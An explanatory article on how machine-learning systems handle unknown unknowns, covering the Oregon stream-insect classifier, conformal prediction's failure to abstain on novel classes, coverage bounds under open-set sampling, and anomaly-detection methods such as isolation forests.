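# Unknown unknowns in machine learning: conformal prediction, anomaly detection and cautious action in open worlds

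## What a learning system leaves out of its model

In machine learning, an *unknown unknown* is an aspect of the world that a system's model does not represent at all, such as a kind of object that has no label or a consequence of an action that no variable records. Engineers train learning systems on a limited set of examples and then use them in places that contain things missing from those examples. Researchers study how a system could detect that its model lacks something and how it should then act.

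A project at Oregon State University ran into the difficulty in a fairly harmless setting. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys stream insects every year because they are evidence of a stream's health, and specialists must identify each netted specimen at least to genus. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes an attempt to automate this slow work with a *classifier*, a program that takes an input (here a photograph) and returns one label from a fixed list. The list had 54 entries, covering most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the Pacific Northwest. Entomologists collected 100 specimens for each entry, and the classifier labelled about 90 percent of test photographs correctly, according to *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024).

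Those test photographs all showed insects from the 54 groups, but a net in a real stream also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other species of insect. The Oregon group had used discriminative training, which divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. Every image falls in some region, even a photograph of a twig, so the classifier was certain to mislabel everything outside its list. Present-day neural networks have the same problem. For an image x, the network computes a score ℓₖ for each label k and converts the scores into probabilities, P(k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). The 54 probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows, leaving no probability for "none of these".

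An obvious remedy is to *abstain*, or return no label, when the highest probability is low. The system can then make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is rejecting a familiar input as novel, and a *missed alarm* is accepting a novel input as familiar. Raising the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false alarms. The insect classifier's equal error rate, the value at which the two error rates match, was above 20 percent, which Dietterich judged unacceptable.

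The harm these errors do depends on how many of the objects are novel. Suppose the system wrongly rejects exactly 20 percent of familiar insects and wrongly accepts exactly 20 percent of novel objects. If a net holds 1,000 objects and 300 are novel, the system discards 140 of the 700 familiar insects and accepts 60 novel objects, so about one in ten accepted objects has no correct label available. If 700 are novel, the system accepts 140 of them and only 240 familiar insects, and the proportion rises to more than a third. Ecologists use the counts of each species to assess pollution, and those counts would be wrong with no sign of the error in the output.

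A longer list of labels is only a partial solution. Dietterich's 2024 talk puts the number of freshwater insect species worldwide at about 76,000, and *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of all species on Earth are completely unknown. Detection has improved considerably, however. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate boundary around each known species, trains with photographs of extra species that are not on the list, and gives each specimen an *anomaly score*, a measure of how unusual it is. A randomly chosen specimen of a local unknown species gets a higher score than a randomly chosen specimen of a known one about 96 times in 100. On a separate collection from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, the ranking was equally good, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which also depends on how rare the novel specimens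 are, was only 38.8 out of 100. When novel specimens are rare, even a good ranking can produce many false alarms.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Dietterich divides the history of artificial intelligence by the kind of ignorance researchers tackled. From 1958 to about 1984, they worked on chess, theorem proving and stacking toy blocks, where the program had every relevant fact and lacked only the time to compute. From about 1980, they turned to problems like medical diagnosis, in which the disease is hidden and the symptoms are evidence, and they expressed their uncertainty as probabilities. A *known unknown* is a quantity that a model represents with a variable and a probability for each value the variable might take. For example, the insect classifier might give 60 percent to one stonefly and 40 percent to another. But none of its 54 probabilities is for a twig, so it cannot represent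 that possibility.

Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning and the Unknown* that inputs from unknown classes need not appear uncertain to a learning system. Low confidence means that an image lies near a border between known groups, and a beetle that shares its outline with one stonefly may lie far from any border. Tan and colleagues start from the same observation, since a new species often resembles one particular known species and the system confidently misidentifies it. Boult and colleagues also doubt the value of an extra "garbage" label for everything else, because it can be trained only on the irrelevant images that someone thought to collect.

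*Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) defines the *closed-world assumption* as the premise that all classes and data distributions are known and stay fixed from training through use. In an *open world*, classes, conditions or effects absent from training can occur. SAIL-ON, a US research programme on agents in open worlds, used a broader notion. Under its definition, quoted in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), a situation is novel if it violates an agent's implicit or explicit assumptions about the external world, including other agents. Novelty in this sense is relative to a model, so the same object can be novel to one car and familiar to another.

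Dietterich's 2024 talk describes a set of nested regions. The task lies inside the modelled universe, which holds whatever the system can represent. Around that lies the known universe, which holds everything the designer knows about, and around that the possible universe, which presumably has no bounds. In a narrow system like the insect classifier, training produces only the features that separate the 54 groups, so the modelled universe shrinks to the size of the task. Twigs fall outside it, although the designers knew that streams contain them. This does not quite fit Dietterich's 2015 description of unknown unknowns as aspects that a system's designers "have not anticipated at all". Many unknown unknowns are missing only from the system's model, and those are easier to fix.

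Foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, have had their largest effect on the gap between the known universe and the modelled one. Dietterich now draws their modelled universe as nearly identical to the known universe, but warns that what they have learned may be unreliable. The possible universe is still larger than both. People can also reintroduce a closed list when they use a model, for example by asking it to choose among 54 names, which limits its answer to those names whatever else it has learned. *TerraIncognita (2025)*, a benchmark on the discovery of insect species, attributes closed-set biases in vision-language models to the limited set of queries they receive.

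### Why no model is complete

The *qualification problem*, an old problem in logical artificial intelligence, is that nobody can list all the preconditions of an action. It is one reason a system cannot model everything. To start, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts, and also, in an example that Dietterich repeats, no potato in the tail pipe. *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however long the list grows, anyone can think of another requirement.

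McCarthy responded with a rule of conjecture, under which the program assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If those facts don't imply an obstacle, such as a missing oar, the program concludes that the boat is usable. It withdraws that conclusion if someone then adds that the boat leaks. This lets the program plan, but McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account.

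He also considered the reply that it would be better to assign a small probability to each unlikely obstacle. He objected that people planning a crossing do not normally include a sea monster, or an unmentioned bridge, in the *sample space*, the set of outcomes to which the probabilities apply. An outcome outside that set has no probability, not even a small one. One could reserve some probability for "something else", but would then need evidence for how large that share should be and when it should grow.

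The *ramification problem* concerns the consequences of an action. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) begins with someone flipping a switch. A light goes out, a person in the dark room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, the set implodes, and the fire alarm goes off.

Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are both closed: sw₁ ∧ sw₂ ≡ light. Switch 2 is closed, switch 1 is open and the lamp is off. If switch 1 is then closed, the formula can be satisfied in two ways: the lamp comes on, or switch 2 opens. Even in this small case, only knowledge of causes rules out the second outcome. Thielscher therefore adds statements such as "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on, provided switch 2 is closed", and applies them one after another until the state is consistent. The alternative is to write out every outcome in advance, which Thielscher calculates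 would take 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate laws for a switch that belongs to n sub-circuits, each with its own switch and bulb. When n is 20, that is about two million laws.

Thielscher's causal statements cover only the indirect effects that follow from laws somebody has written down. Dietterich uses the term more widely, for the impossibility of listing every consequence. If the model includes a lamp but no people, it cannot be used to predict the accident in the dark room.

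Completeness would be a poor goal even if it were possible. Dietterich roughly summarises the theory of machine learning as

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size,

so that a model ten times as complex needs about ten times the data for the same error rate. Every addition to a model may also bring in a mistake, which inference can then spread. He concludes that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model of the world.

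### Three kinds of failure

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the training examples come from: how often each kind of specimen occurs, in what light and at what angle. Standard guarantees in learning theory hold only if the data met in use come from the same distribution. Some methods get by with a weaker condition. Data are *exchangeable* if their joint distribution is the same in every order, so that

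P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n))

for every reordering σ. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy this. Suppose 100 specimens and then one more come from an exchangeable sequence, and some fixed rule scores how strange each is. Ties aside, the newcomer is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels in place of a single one, builds its guarantee on that fact.

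A *novel class* is a category that did not occur in the training data. Dietterich gives the example of an automated car encountering a Onewheel, an electric board that balances on a single wheel. If the car's classifier has labels only for categories such as bicycles and pedestrians, every label it can return is wrong, so it should abstain. Exchangeability also fails, because the Onewheels all come at the end of the combined sequence of training and test data.

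*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a system meets in use. For example, a car trained in clear weather may drive into fog or smoke, hazards that Kumar (2016) mentions in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. The road still holds only trucks and pedestrians, which the classifier has labels for, but it may no longer pick the right ones, and its confidence may no longer match its accuracy. The arrival of a novel class is technically a distribution shift too, but it needs a different repair. Labelled pictures taken in fog may be enough for the trucks, while the Onewheel needs a new label.

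An *unmodelled effect* requires a system that acts. Such a system, called an *agent*, makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. The agent also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. Its *policy* assigns an action to each state, and the usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward. This is called a Markov decision process. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries to learn a good policy from the states, actions and rewards it experiences.

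If neither the state nor the reward includes some effect, the agent has no reason to avoid it. Dietterich gives the example of a car that must keep two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps clear, so the car measures more than two metres and records a safe pass. But the car's approach caused the jump, and without the jump the distance would have been too small. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might never raise an alarm, because such near misses could have happened throughout training, with the deployment data exchangeable with the training data.

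### The 2015 proposal

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants. The teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Dietterich led one of the teams, with a recommended grant of $200,000. The abstract of the team's proposal, *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, describes planned work on classifiers, reinforcement learners and the choice of variables.

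For classifiers, the team planned to extend conformal prediction with scores taken from anomaly detectors. A *nonconformity score* measures how badly an input and a proposed label fit the earlier data. Many such scores compare labels with one another, and a twig may well fit one stonefly group better than the other 53. A score from an anomaly detector would instead measure how far the twig lies from the earlier specimens, so the twig should fit none of the labels. In the abstract, the team expected this to make classifiers safe under novel classes and also under "arbitrary changes in the input distribution". The second expectation is ambitious, because the conformal guarantee depends on exchangeability, which an arbitrary change destroys. Any promise about such changes therefore has to rest on some other assumption.

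For reinforcement learners, the project aimed to minimise the risk from unknown unknowns. Kumar reproduces its plain-language summary, in which the system first makes sure that its actions avoid unsafe outcomes, only then maximises utility, and asks people for help. An agent that only maximises expected utility will accept a small probability of disaster if the gain is large enough. Discarding unsafe actions first prevents this, however large the gain. But if the agent relies on its own model to decide which actions are unsafe, the decision won't account for effects missing from that model.

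That is presumably why the abstract also recommends that AI systems take in as many variables as possible, both to detect anomalous data and to reveal unknown *side effects*, consequences of an action that the agent's objective or model does not mention. A car that recorded how pedestrians move, as well as how far away they are, would have some record of the jump. This principle conflicts with Dietterich's formula, in which a more complex model needs more data. The two can be reconciled to some extent, because a system can monitor a variable for odd values without using it to choose labels or actions. Even so, each extra variable gives harmless events another way to look anomalous, which leads to false alarms.

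## Conformal prediction and what it does with an unseen class

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that converts the output of any classifier into a *prediction set*, a set of labels for one input. The user chooses an error level, a, and the sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − a. This probability is the *coverage*. If a photograph could show either of two stonefly species, the set should contain both names, and a person can look at the specimen. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998.

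Conformal prediction appealed to the Oregon group because it can output an empty set of labels. None of the 54 insect labels fits a twig, so an empty set would be the right output for one. Before adding anomaly scores to the method, the group tested whether the standard version already output empty sets for such objects.

### From scores to a set of labels

The original version, full conformal prediction, retrains the classifier for every candidate label of every new input, which is far too slow for most neural networks. *Split* conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, trains it only once. The procedure has four steps:

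1. Divide the labelled data into a training set and a *calibration set* of n examples, and train the classifier on the training set alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) for input x and label y, where a high value means a bad fit. Compute it for each calibration example with its true label, to get n numbers S₁, …, Sₙ.
3. For a new input x, take each label y on the list in turn and compute p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x, y)) / (n + 1).
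4. Return every label with p(y) > a.

The *conformal p-value* p(y) is the proportion of examples, counting the new one, that fit their labels at least as badly as the new input fits y. If p(y) is tiny, hardly any correctly labelled examples fit their labels as badly as the new input fits y, so y is implausible.

Almost any function can serve as the score. In their 2016 talk *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, Fern and Dietterich gave one for each of three common classifiers. For a neural network, they divided the largest output for any other label by the output for the candidate label. For a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each vote for one label, they took the fraction of trees that vote for a different label. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, they divided the distance to the closest example with the candidate label by the distance to the closest example without it.

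In their example, a network labels pictures as human, animal or hybrid, and for one picture it outputs 0.80 for hybrid, 0.15 for animal and 0.05 for human. Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and a = 0.1. The counts in the fourth column below are invented for illustration.

| Label | Output | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p(y) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.80 | 0.15 / 0.80 = 0.19 | 60 | 61/100 = 0.61 | Yes |
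| Animal | 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.15 = 5.3 | 12 | 13/100 = 0.13 | Yes |
| Human | 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 | 3 | 4/100 = 0.04 | No |

The prediction set is {hybrid, animal}. With 99 calibration scores, a label stays in the set if ten or more of them are at least as large as its own score. This is the same as requiring the label's score to be no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. Programs usually compute this threshold, t, and skip the p-values. In general, t is the calibration score in position (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest.

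The set depends on how reliable the network's outputs were on the calibration data. A score above 1 means that the network gave a higher output to some other label than to the true one, so the table shows that it got at least 12 of the 99 calibration examples badly wrong. If a better network had only six calibration scores of 5.3 or more, p(animal) would be 0.07 and the set would shrink to {hybrid}, even with identical outputs for this picture.

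### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes that the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. Because the training data are separate, the same fixed function scores all n + 1 examples, so their scores are exchangeable too. Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the new input with its *true* label. If there are no ties, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when the scores are ranked from largest to smallest.

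If it takes place r, exactly r − 1 calibration scores are larger, so the p-value of the true label is r/(n + 1). The set omits the true label only if this is a or less, which means that r is at most a(n + 1). The number of such places is a(n + 1), rounded down, and therefore

P(the set omits the true label) ≤ a(n + 1) / (n + 1) = a.

With 99 calibration scores and a = 0.1, the set omits the true label if the true label's score is among the ten largest of 100, so coverage is exactly 90 percent when there are no ties. Ties can only increase the true label's p-value, and therefore coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, without ties, coverage with n calibration scores exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

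The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the classifier. A useless network still gets 90 percent coverage, though its sets will be too large for anyone to want. Besides exchangeability, the proof has a condition that is easy to overlook: the true label must be on the program's list, because the argument relies on that label's p-value and the program computes p-values only for listed labels.

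### Average coverage and coverage within a class

The 90 percent is an average in several respects. One is that it averages over possible calibration sets, so any particular set may give higher or lower coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution for independent data without ties. If a(n + 1) is a whole number, the long-run coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − a)(n + 1) and a(n + 1). For a = 0.1, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 scores and about one with 999.

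More worryingly, the guarantee holds only on average across classes. Suppose nine in ten insects belong to common species, and the prediction sets always contain the right name for these and never for the rest. Coverage is still 90 percent, even though the sets always miss the rare species.

A stricter version of the method provides the coverage within each class separately. It compares the new input, provisionally labelled y, only with the nᵧ calibration examples that really belong to class y:

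p(y) = (1 + number of scores in class y at least as large as s(x, y)) / (nᵧ + 1).

The proof is the same as before, applied within one class, but this version needs more data. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(nᵧ + 1), so with a = 0.1 a label with eight or fewer calibration examples is always in the prediction set. For the 54 insect labels, the method would need at least 486 calibration specimens before it could exclude every label, or 5,346 at a = 0.01.

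An unpublished test on handwritten digits may have been affected by this problem. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 lecture, Dietterich describes a random forest with a separate conformal threshold for each digit and an error level of 0.001. All ten thresholds were zero. The prediction sets contained the right digit 99.97 percent of the time, but 72 percent of them held more than one digit, and Dietterich counted these as abstentions. A much simpler rule, which rejects an image if its highest class probability is below a fixed value, rejected only 33.4 percent and was right 99.87 percent of the time. Dietterich concluded that conformal prediction is "not good for Rejection", but added that more experiments were needed. The test was severe, since an error level of 0.001 requires 999 calibration examples of each digit.

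An even stronger guarantee would be 90 percent coverage at every individual input, but *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that this is impossible for arbitrary continuous distributions.

Coverage within each class gives a novel class no useful protection. The class has no calibration examples, so the formula gives p(y) = (1 + 0)/(0 + 1) = 1 for every input. If the designers added a "something else" label without any examples of it, that label would appear in every prediction set, for stoneflies and twigs alike.

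### Ambiguity and the empty set

A program can reach 100 percent coverage by returning all the labels every time, so coverage alone cannot show whether a method is useful. Fern and Dietterich therefore measured *ambiguity* as well:

ambiguity = (number of labels in the set − 1) / (number of labels on the list − 1).

A single label has ambiguity 0, and the full list of labels has ambiguity 1. With three labels, {animal, hybrid} has ambiguity 1/2. The empty set has negative ambiguity, −1/2 with three labels and −1/9 with ten. The aim is to minimize average ambiguity while meeting the coverage target.

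This is a convenient measure for familiar inputs, but its average can mislead. With ten labels, equal numbers of empty and two-label sets average to zero, the same as if every set had a single label. The difference matters for novel inputs, because a single label is a confident mistake and an empty set is a correct refusal.

The threshold t determines whether a prediction set can be empty. With the ratio score for neural networks, the network's top-ranked label always scores 1 or less, and every other label scores 1 or more. If t is 1 or above, every set includes the top-ranked label, so no input can produce an empty set, not even random noise. t reaches this level whenever the network's error rate on the calibration set is clearly higher than a. At a = 0.1, for example, a network with 85 percent accuracy never returns an empty set.

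If t is below 1, a set holds one label or none, and it is empty when the top label's lead over the next is too small. Suppose a network is 97 percent accurate and a is still 0.1. Without ties, the sets must omit the true label about 10 percent of the time, and the network's mistakes account for at most 3 points of that. Empty sets for familiar inputs must therefore account for at least about 7 points.

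So an empty set is an unreliable sign that an input is novel. Raising the allowed error rate produces more empty sets for both novel and familiar inputs, and the method does not guarantee that stranger inputs will get them more often.

### The 2016 experiments

Fern and Dietterich illustrated the open-world problem with a picture of a monster. A classifier with the labels human, animal and hybrid has no correct label for it, so the only reasonable output is the empty set. They tested how often conformal prediction returns the empty set in such cases.

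They first tested the method on familiar classes, using random forests on four small datasets: 452 heart-rhythm records with 13 labels in very uneven numbers, 2,126 fetal heart recordings with 10 labels, 2,310 image segments with 8 labels, and 150 iris flowers with 3 labels. They also tested it with a convolutional neural network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In all of these tests, ambiguity was close to zero even with little data, and Kumar reports that coverage met its stated level.

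For the open-world tests, they withheld one label from each forest's training set and then gave the forest examples of the missing class. They gave the CIFAR-10 network sprites from the dungeon-exploration game Nethack, which are tiny drawings unrelated to the network's ten categories. They plotted ambiguity for the novel inputs alone, so that good results on familiar inputs would not mask bad results on novel ones.

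The team called the results "terrible". In all but one case, the models practically never abstained. As the training set grew, the random forests became "very confident" that the novel examples belonged to a known class, and the network showed a similar effect, according to the project's progress report, which Kumar reproduces.

These tests were small, using only a few data sets and an early generation of image classifier. A withheld class can also be hard to tell from the others, since one abnormal heart rhythm may look much like another, and a human expert without the right label might make the same mistake. The Nethack result is stronger evidence because a person would not mistake a drawing of a dungeon monster for a photograph of a truck, yet the network's prediction sets gave no warning.

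Later work has found much the same with newer scores. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, calibrated a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, and then showed it pictures of places from another collection, Places365. They set a at 0.1 and compared the average size of the sets for three widely used scores:

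| Score | How it treats a label | Familiar images | Places365 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | Adds up the outputs from the most probable label down to this one | 3.17 | 6.18 |
| RAPS | Does the same, with a penalty for long sets | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| SAPS | Uses the highest output and the label's rank | 2.87 | 3.78 |

With APS the sets roughly doubled in size, which gives some warning. With RAPS and SAPS they grew by less than one label out of a possible 100. A user who saw a set of four labels would have little reason to suspect that the image came from a different collection. The comparison is imperfect because CIFAR-100 has a few categories of its own for places, such as forest and sea, but these are a small part of the collection. Classifiers that return a single label make similar confident mistakes in astronomy. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues,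 2026) reports that 10 of 11 blazars, a type of bright galactic core left out of training, were labelled as a kind of double star, with an average confidence of 0.79.

### Why an unfamiliar input gets a small set

The ratio score for neural networks shows the cause most clearly. A network's probabilities are the exponentials of its raw scores ℓₖ, all divided by the same sum. When the nonconformity score divides one probability by another, that sum cancels:

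s(x, k) = exp(largest ℓⱼ among the other labels − ℓₖ).

The outputs depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose one picture has raw scores of 10 for hybrid, 8.3 for animal and 7.2 for human, and another has 2, 0.3 and −0.8. Both pictures produce outputs of about 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so both get the same prediction set. If the second picture's low raw scores were a sign that it resembled nothing in the training data, the conformal predictor could not use them.

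The same cancellation occurs with nearest neighbours. If a familiar input lies 1 unit from the closest animal and 4 units from the closest example of anything else, its score for "animal" is the ratio of those distances, 1/4. An input 100 units from the closest animal and 400 from the closest example of anything else also scores 1/4, although it is far from all the training data. In a random forest, each tree must vote for a label on the list, so the votes always add up to 100 percent, as a network's probabilities do.

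All of these scores compare the known labels with one another, so a novel input that resembles one known class more than the rest looks like an easy case and gets a small set. It looks difficult only if it falls near a border between known classes, where the set may be empty or large, depending on the threshold. The classifier learned those borders from stoneflies alone, so where a twig falls relative to them is largely a matter of chance.

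The harm from extra training data probably has a related cause. When a forest has few training examples, its trees make different predictions, which spreads the votes for any input over several labels. With more examples, the trees come to rely on the same features. They also apply those features to a novel input, so their votes agree on a label without good evidence for it. The forest also becomes more accurate, which lowers the calibration scores and therefore the threshold, so the runner-up labels drop out of the set. A lower threshold should also produce more empty sets, but only for inputs on which the votes are still split.

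A further difficulty is that neural networks often give probabilities that are too high. In a CIFAR-100 example from Akhavan Attar and colleagues, the network ranked the true label 27th and gave its top label a probability of 0.998, almost the same as the 1.0 it gave for an easy photograph that it classified correctly. Calibration compensates for overconfidence on familiar classes, because each confident mistake in the calibration set produces a large score, which raises the threshold. It can't do the same for novel classes, because the calibration set contains no examples of them.

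### A ceiling on coverage

The Oregon experiments violated exchangeability because the novel examples all came after calibration. Conformal prediction might cope better if new classes appeared at a steady rate throughout, as rare species do when biologists keep sampling the same stream. The data would then be exchangeable, and the only remaining problem would be the incomplete list of labels.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, proved that coverage can still fall far below its target. Let P(new) be the probability that the next example has a label that did not occur among the n labelled ones. If the program uses only the labels it has seen, the scores have no ties and P(new) is greater than a, then

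1 − a − P(new) ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − P(new).

The upper limit holds because a set that contains only old labels fails every time a new label occurs. The lower limit holds because a set can omit the true label in only two ways. The label may be new, which has probability P(new), or it may be an old label that the conformal procedure wrongly excluded, which has probability at most a. The failure rate is therefore at most P(new) + a. If P(new) is well below a, the upper limit is the usual one, 1 − a + 1/(n + 1), but the lower limit still falls by P(new).

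The paper works out a case with the Dirichlet process, a standard model of sampling in which new labels never run out. A number called the concentration, θ, controls how often they appear. After n examples, the next label is new with probability θ/(θ + n). Otherwise it repeats an old label, with common labels more likely to recur than rare ones. If θ = 100 and n = 100, then

P(new) = 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

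With a = 0.1, a user would expect 90 percent coverage, but the actual coverage would be between 40 and 50 percent. The upper limit rises slowly with more data. It does not reach 90 percent until there are 900 labelled examples, and reducing the chance of a new label to 1 percent takes 9,900.

Xie and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data from this model, with 2,000 labelled examples and concentrations from 0 to 1,000. Standard conformal prediction fell further below its 90 percent target as new labels became more common. At the highest concentration, a third of new examples have new labels, so coverage cannot exceed about 67 percent. They also tested the standard method on photographs of celebrities, drawing 2,000 identities from a collection of more than 10,000. It missed its 80 percent target when there were few labelled photographs, because many of the people in the test were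 not in the labelled set.

Part of the guarantee still holds. The probability that the next label is an old one *and* the set omits it is at most a. This limit is a share of all examples, so the error rate among examples with old labels can be higher than a. If a is 10 percent and half of all examples have new labels, the sets could omit the true label for up to 20 percent of the examples with old labels.

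A similar calculation applies when novel inputs come from outside the training distribution. Let π be the fraction of inputs that are novel, and suppose the familiar ones are still exchangeable with the calibration set. Coverage is then about (1 − π)(1 − a). If 300 of the 1,000 objects in a net are novel and a = 0.1, coverage is about 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent.

Suppose, though, that the program behaved perfectly and returned an empty set for each of those 300 objects. Coverage would still be 63 percent, because an empty set does not contain the true label either. Rejecting a twig therefore lowers coverage as much as labelling it a stonefly. Rejection can count as a success only if the set can contain an entry that is correct for a twig, so the Good–Turing method of Xie and colleagues adds a placeholder for unseen labels.

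Based on their experiments, Fern and Dietterich instead suggested training classifiers in new ways so that they would abstain reliably on novel classes, and putting an anomaly detector in front of the conformal predictor. The detector would pass normal inputs to the predictor and send anomalous ones to a separate handler. This differs somewhat from the 2015 abstract, which proposed building anomaly scores into the conformal method itself. With a separate detector, the conformal predictor only has to choose among known labels, which it had done well in the tests on familiar classes. Fern and Dietterich left open how to choose the detector's threshold and whether the combined system could have any guarantee in an open world.

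## How a system scores unfamiliarity

An anomaly detector that screens inputs for a classifier must give high scores to inputs unlike the training data, even when one known label fits them much better than the rest.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to build a detector. With enough labelled anomalies, one can model them alongside the normal data. Usually there are too few, because computer attackers change their methods and machines fail in new ways. The alternative is to look for statistical outliers and hope that they are the anomalies of interest, which the paper calls the "outliers-as-targets" assumption. This assumption can fail, so a detector meant to find new species may flag an unusually large stonefly of a known species or miss a new species that closely resembles a known one.

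Researchers usually compare detectors by their *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not require choosing a threshold or depend on how rare novel inputs are.

### Isolation forests

An *isolation forest* measures how easily random cuts separate a point from the rest of the data. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced it in 2008. The reasoning, as Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, gives it, is that anomalies are few and different, which makes them easy to isolate. The program builds each tree in the forest as follows:

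1. Draw a small random sample of the training data.
2. Pick a feature at random, and a random value between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the sample.
3. Send the points below that value to one side and the others to the other side.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until every point is alone, the remaining points are identical, or the tree reaches a height limit.

The default settings in Weka's *IsolationForest*, a freely available implementation, are 100 trees with 256 sampled points each. To score a new input x, the program drops it through every tree and counts the cuts on its path. Cao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms*, survey this family of methods. The standard score is

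s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c(n)),

where h(x) is the average number of cuts over all trees and c(n) is the average for a typical point in a sample of n:

c(n) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − 2(n − 1)/n.

An input with a typical path scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter.

Suppose a sample holds three mayflies, 11, 12 and 13 mm long, and a 20 mm piece of twig, and that length is the only feature. The first cut falls at random between 11 and 20 mm. With probability 7/9 it lands between the longest mayfly and the twig, which isolates the twig. Averaged over all possible trees, isolating the twig takes 1.24 cuts, and isolating the 12 mm mayfly, which has neighbours on both sides, takes 2.88. Since c(4) is 2.17, the twig scores 0.67 and the mayfly 0.40. Lecture slides from the University of Bucharest reproduce a larger example from the 2008 paper, in which isolating a normal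 point takes 12 cuts and isolating an anomaly takes 4.

Each cut uses only one feature, so a forest can overlook an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as an insect whose length and width are each normal but which is far too thin for its length. According to the progress report that Kumar reproduces, the Oregon group found that rotating the data at random before cutting helped when features were highly correlated.

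### Distance, density and reconstruction

A simpler score is the distance from the new input to the nearest training example, or the average distance to the k nearest. This score treats all parts of the data alike, although some classes are more spread out than others. If members of one species lie about 1 unit apart and members of another about 5 units apart, a new input 4 units from its nearest neighbour is unusual near the first species but ordinary near the second. The *local outlier factor* corrects for this by dividing the new input's distance to its neighbours by the typical distance among those neighbours.

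*Mahalanobis distance* instead measures how far an input lies from the centre of each known class. If z is the list of features for the input, μₖ is the average for class k, and Σ records how the features vary and correlate within classes, then the score is the smallest value over all classes of

(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

The Σ⁻¹ term scales each deviation relative to the normal variation. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 mm adds 9 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1 mm, but only 1 when it is 3 mm.

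A density method estimates the probability density p(x) of the training data and treats low density as anomalous. A better density model can be a worse detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a single number as input. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar values gives low density to anything far from 0 in either direction, though nearly all the novel values are above 0. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, treats larger values as more anomalous and reaches 0.92, the best possible. But choosing the wrong model for this reason would require knowing where the novel values would fall.

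Another approach is to give the system a second task, which it should fail when the input is unfamiliar. In the early 1990s, Dean Pomerleau had a neural network steer the NavLab van from camera images and also reproduce each image from its own internal features. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable. Modern versions are hard to tune, because a powerful network can learn to compress and restore images of any kind. Dietterich said in his 2024 talk that very few people can get them to work.

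### Letters and the Oregon benchmarks

The Oregon group tested an isolation forest on a standard collection of capital letters. They trained it on A and B alone, then checked whether it could tell new examples of those two from the letters C to Z. With its threshold set to match the false-alarm rate of conformal prediction, the forest caught considerably more of the new letters. But Dietterich reported that keeping its missed-alarm rate under 5 percent meant a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. In the stream survey, a detector with that false-alarm rate would throw away half of the stoneflies.

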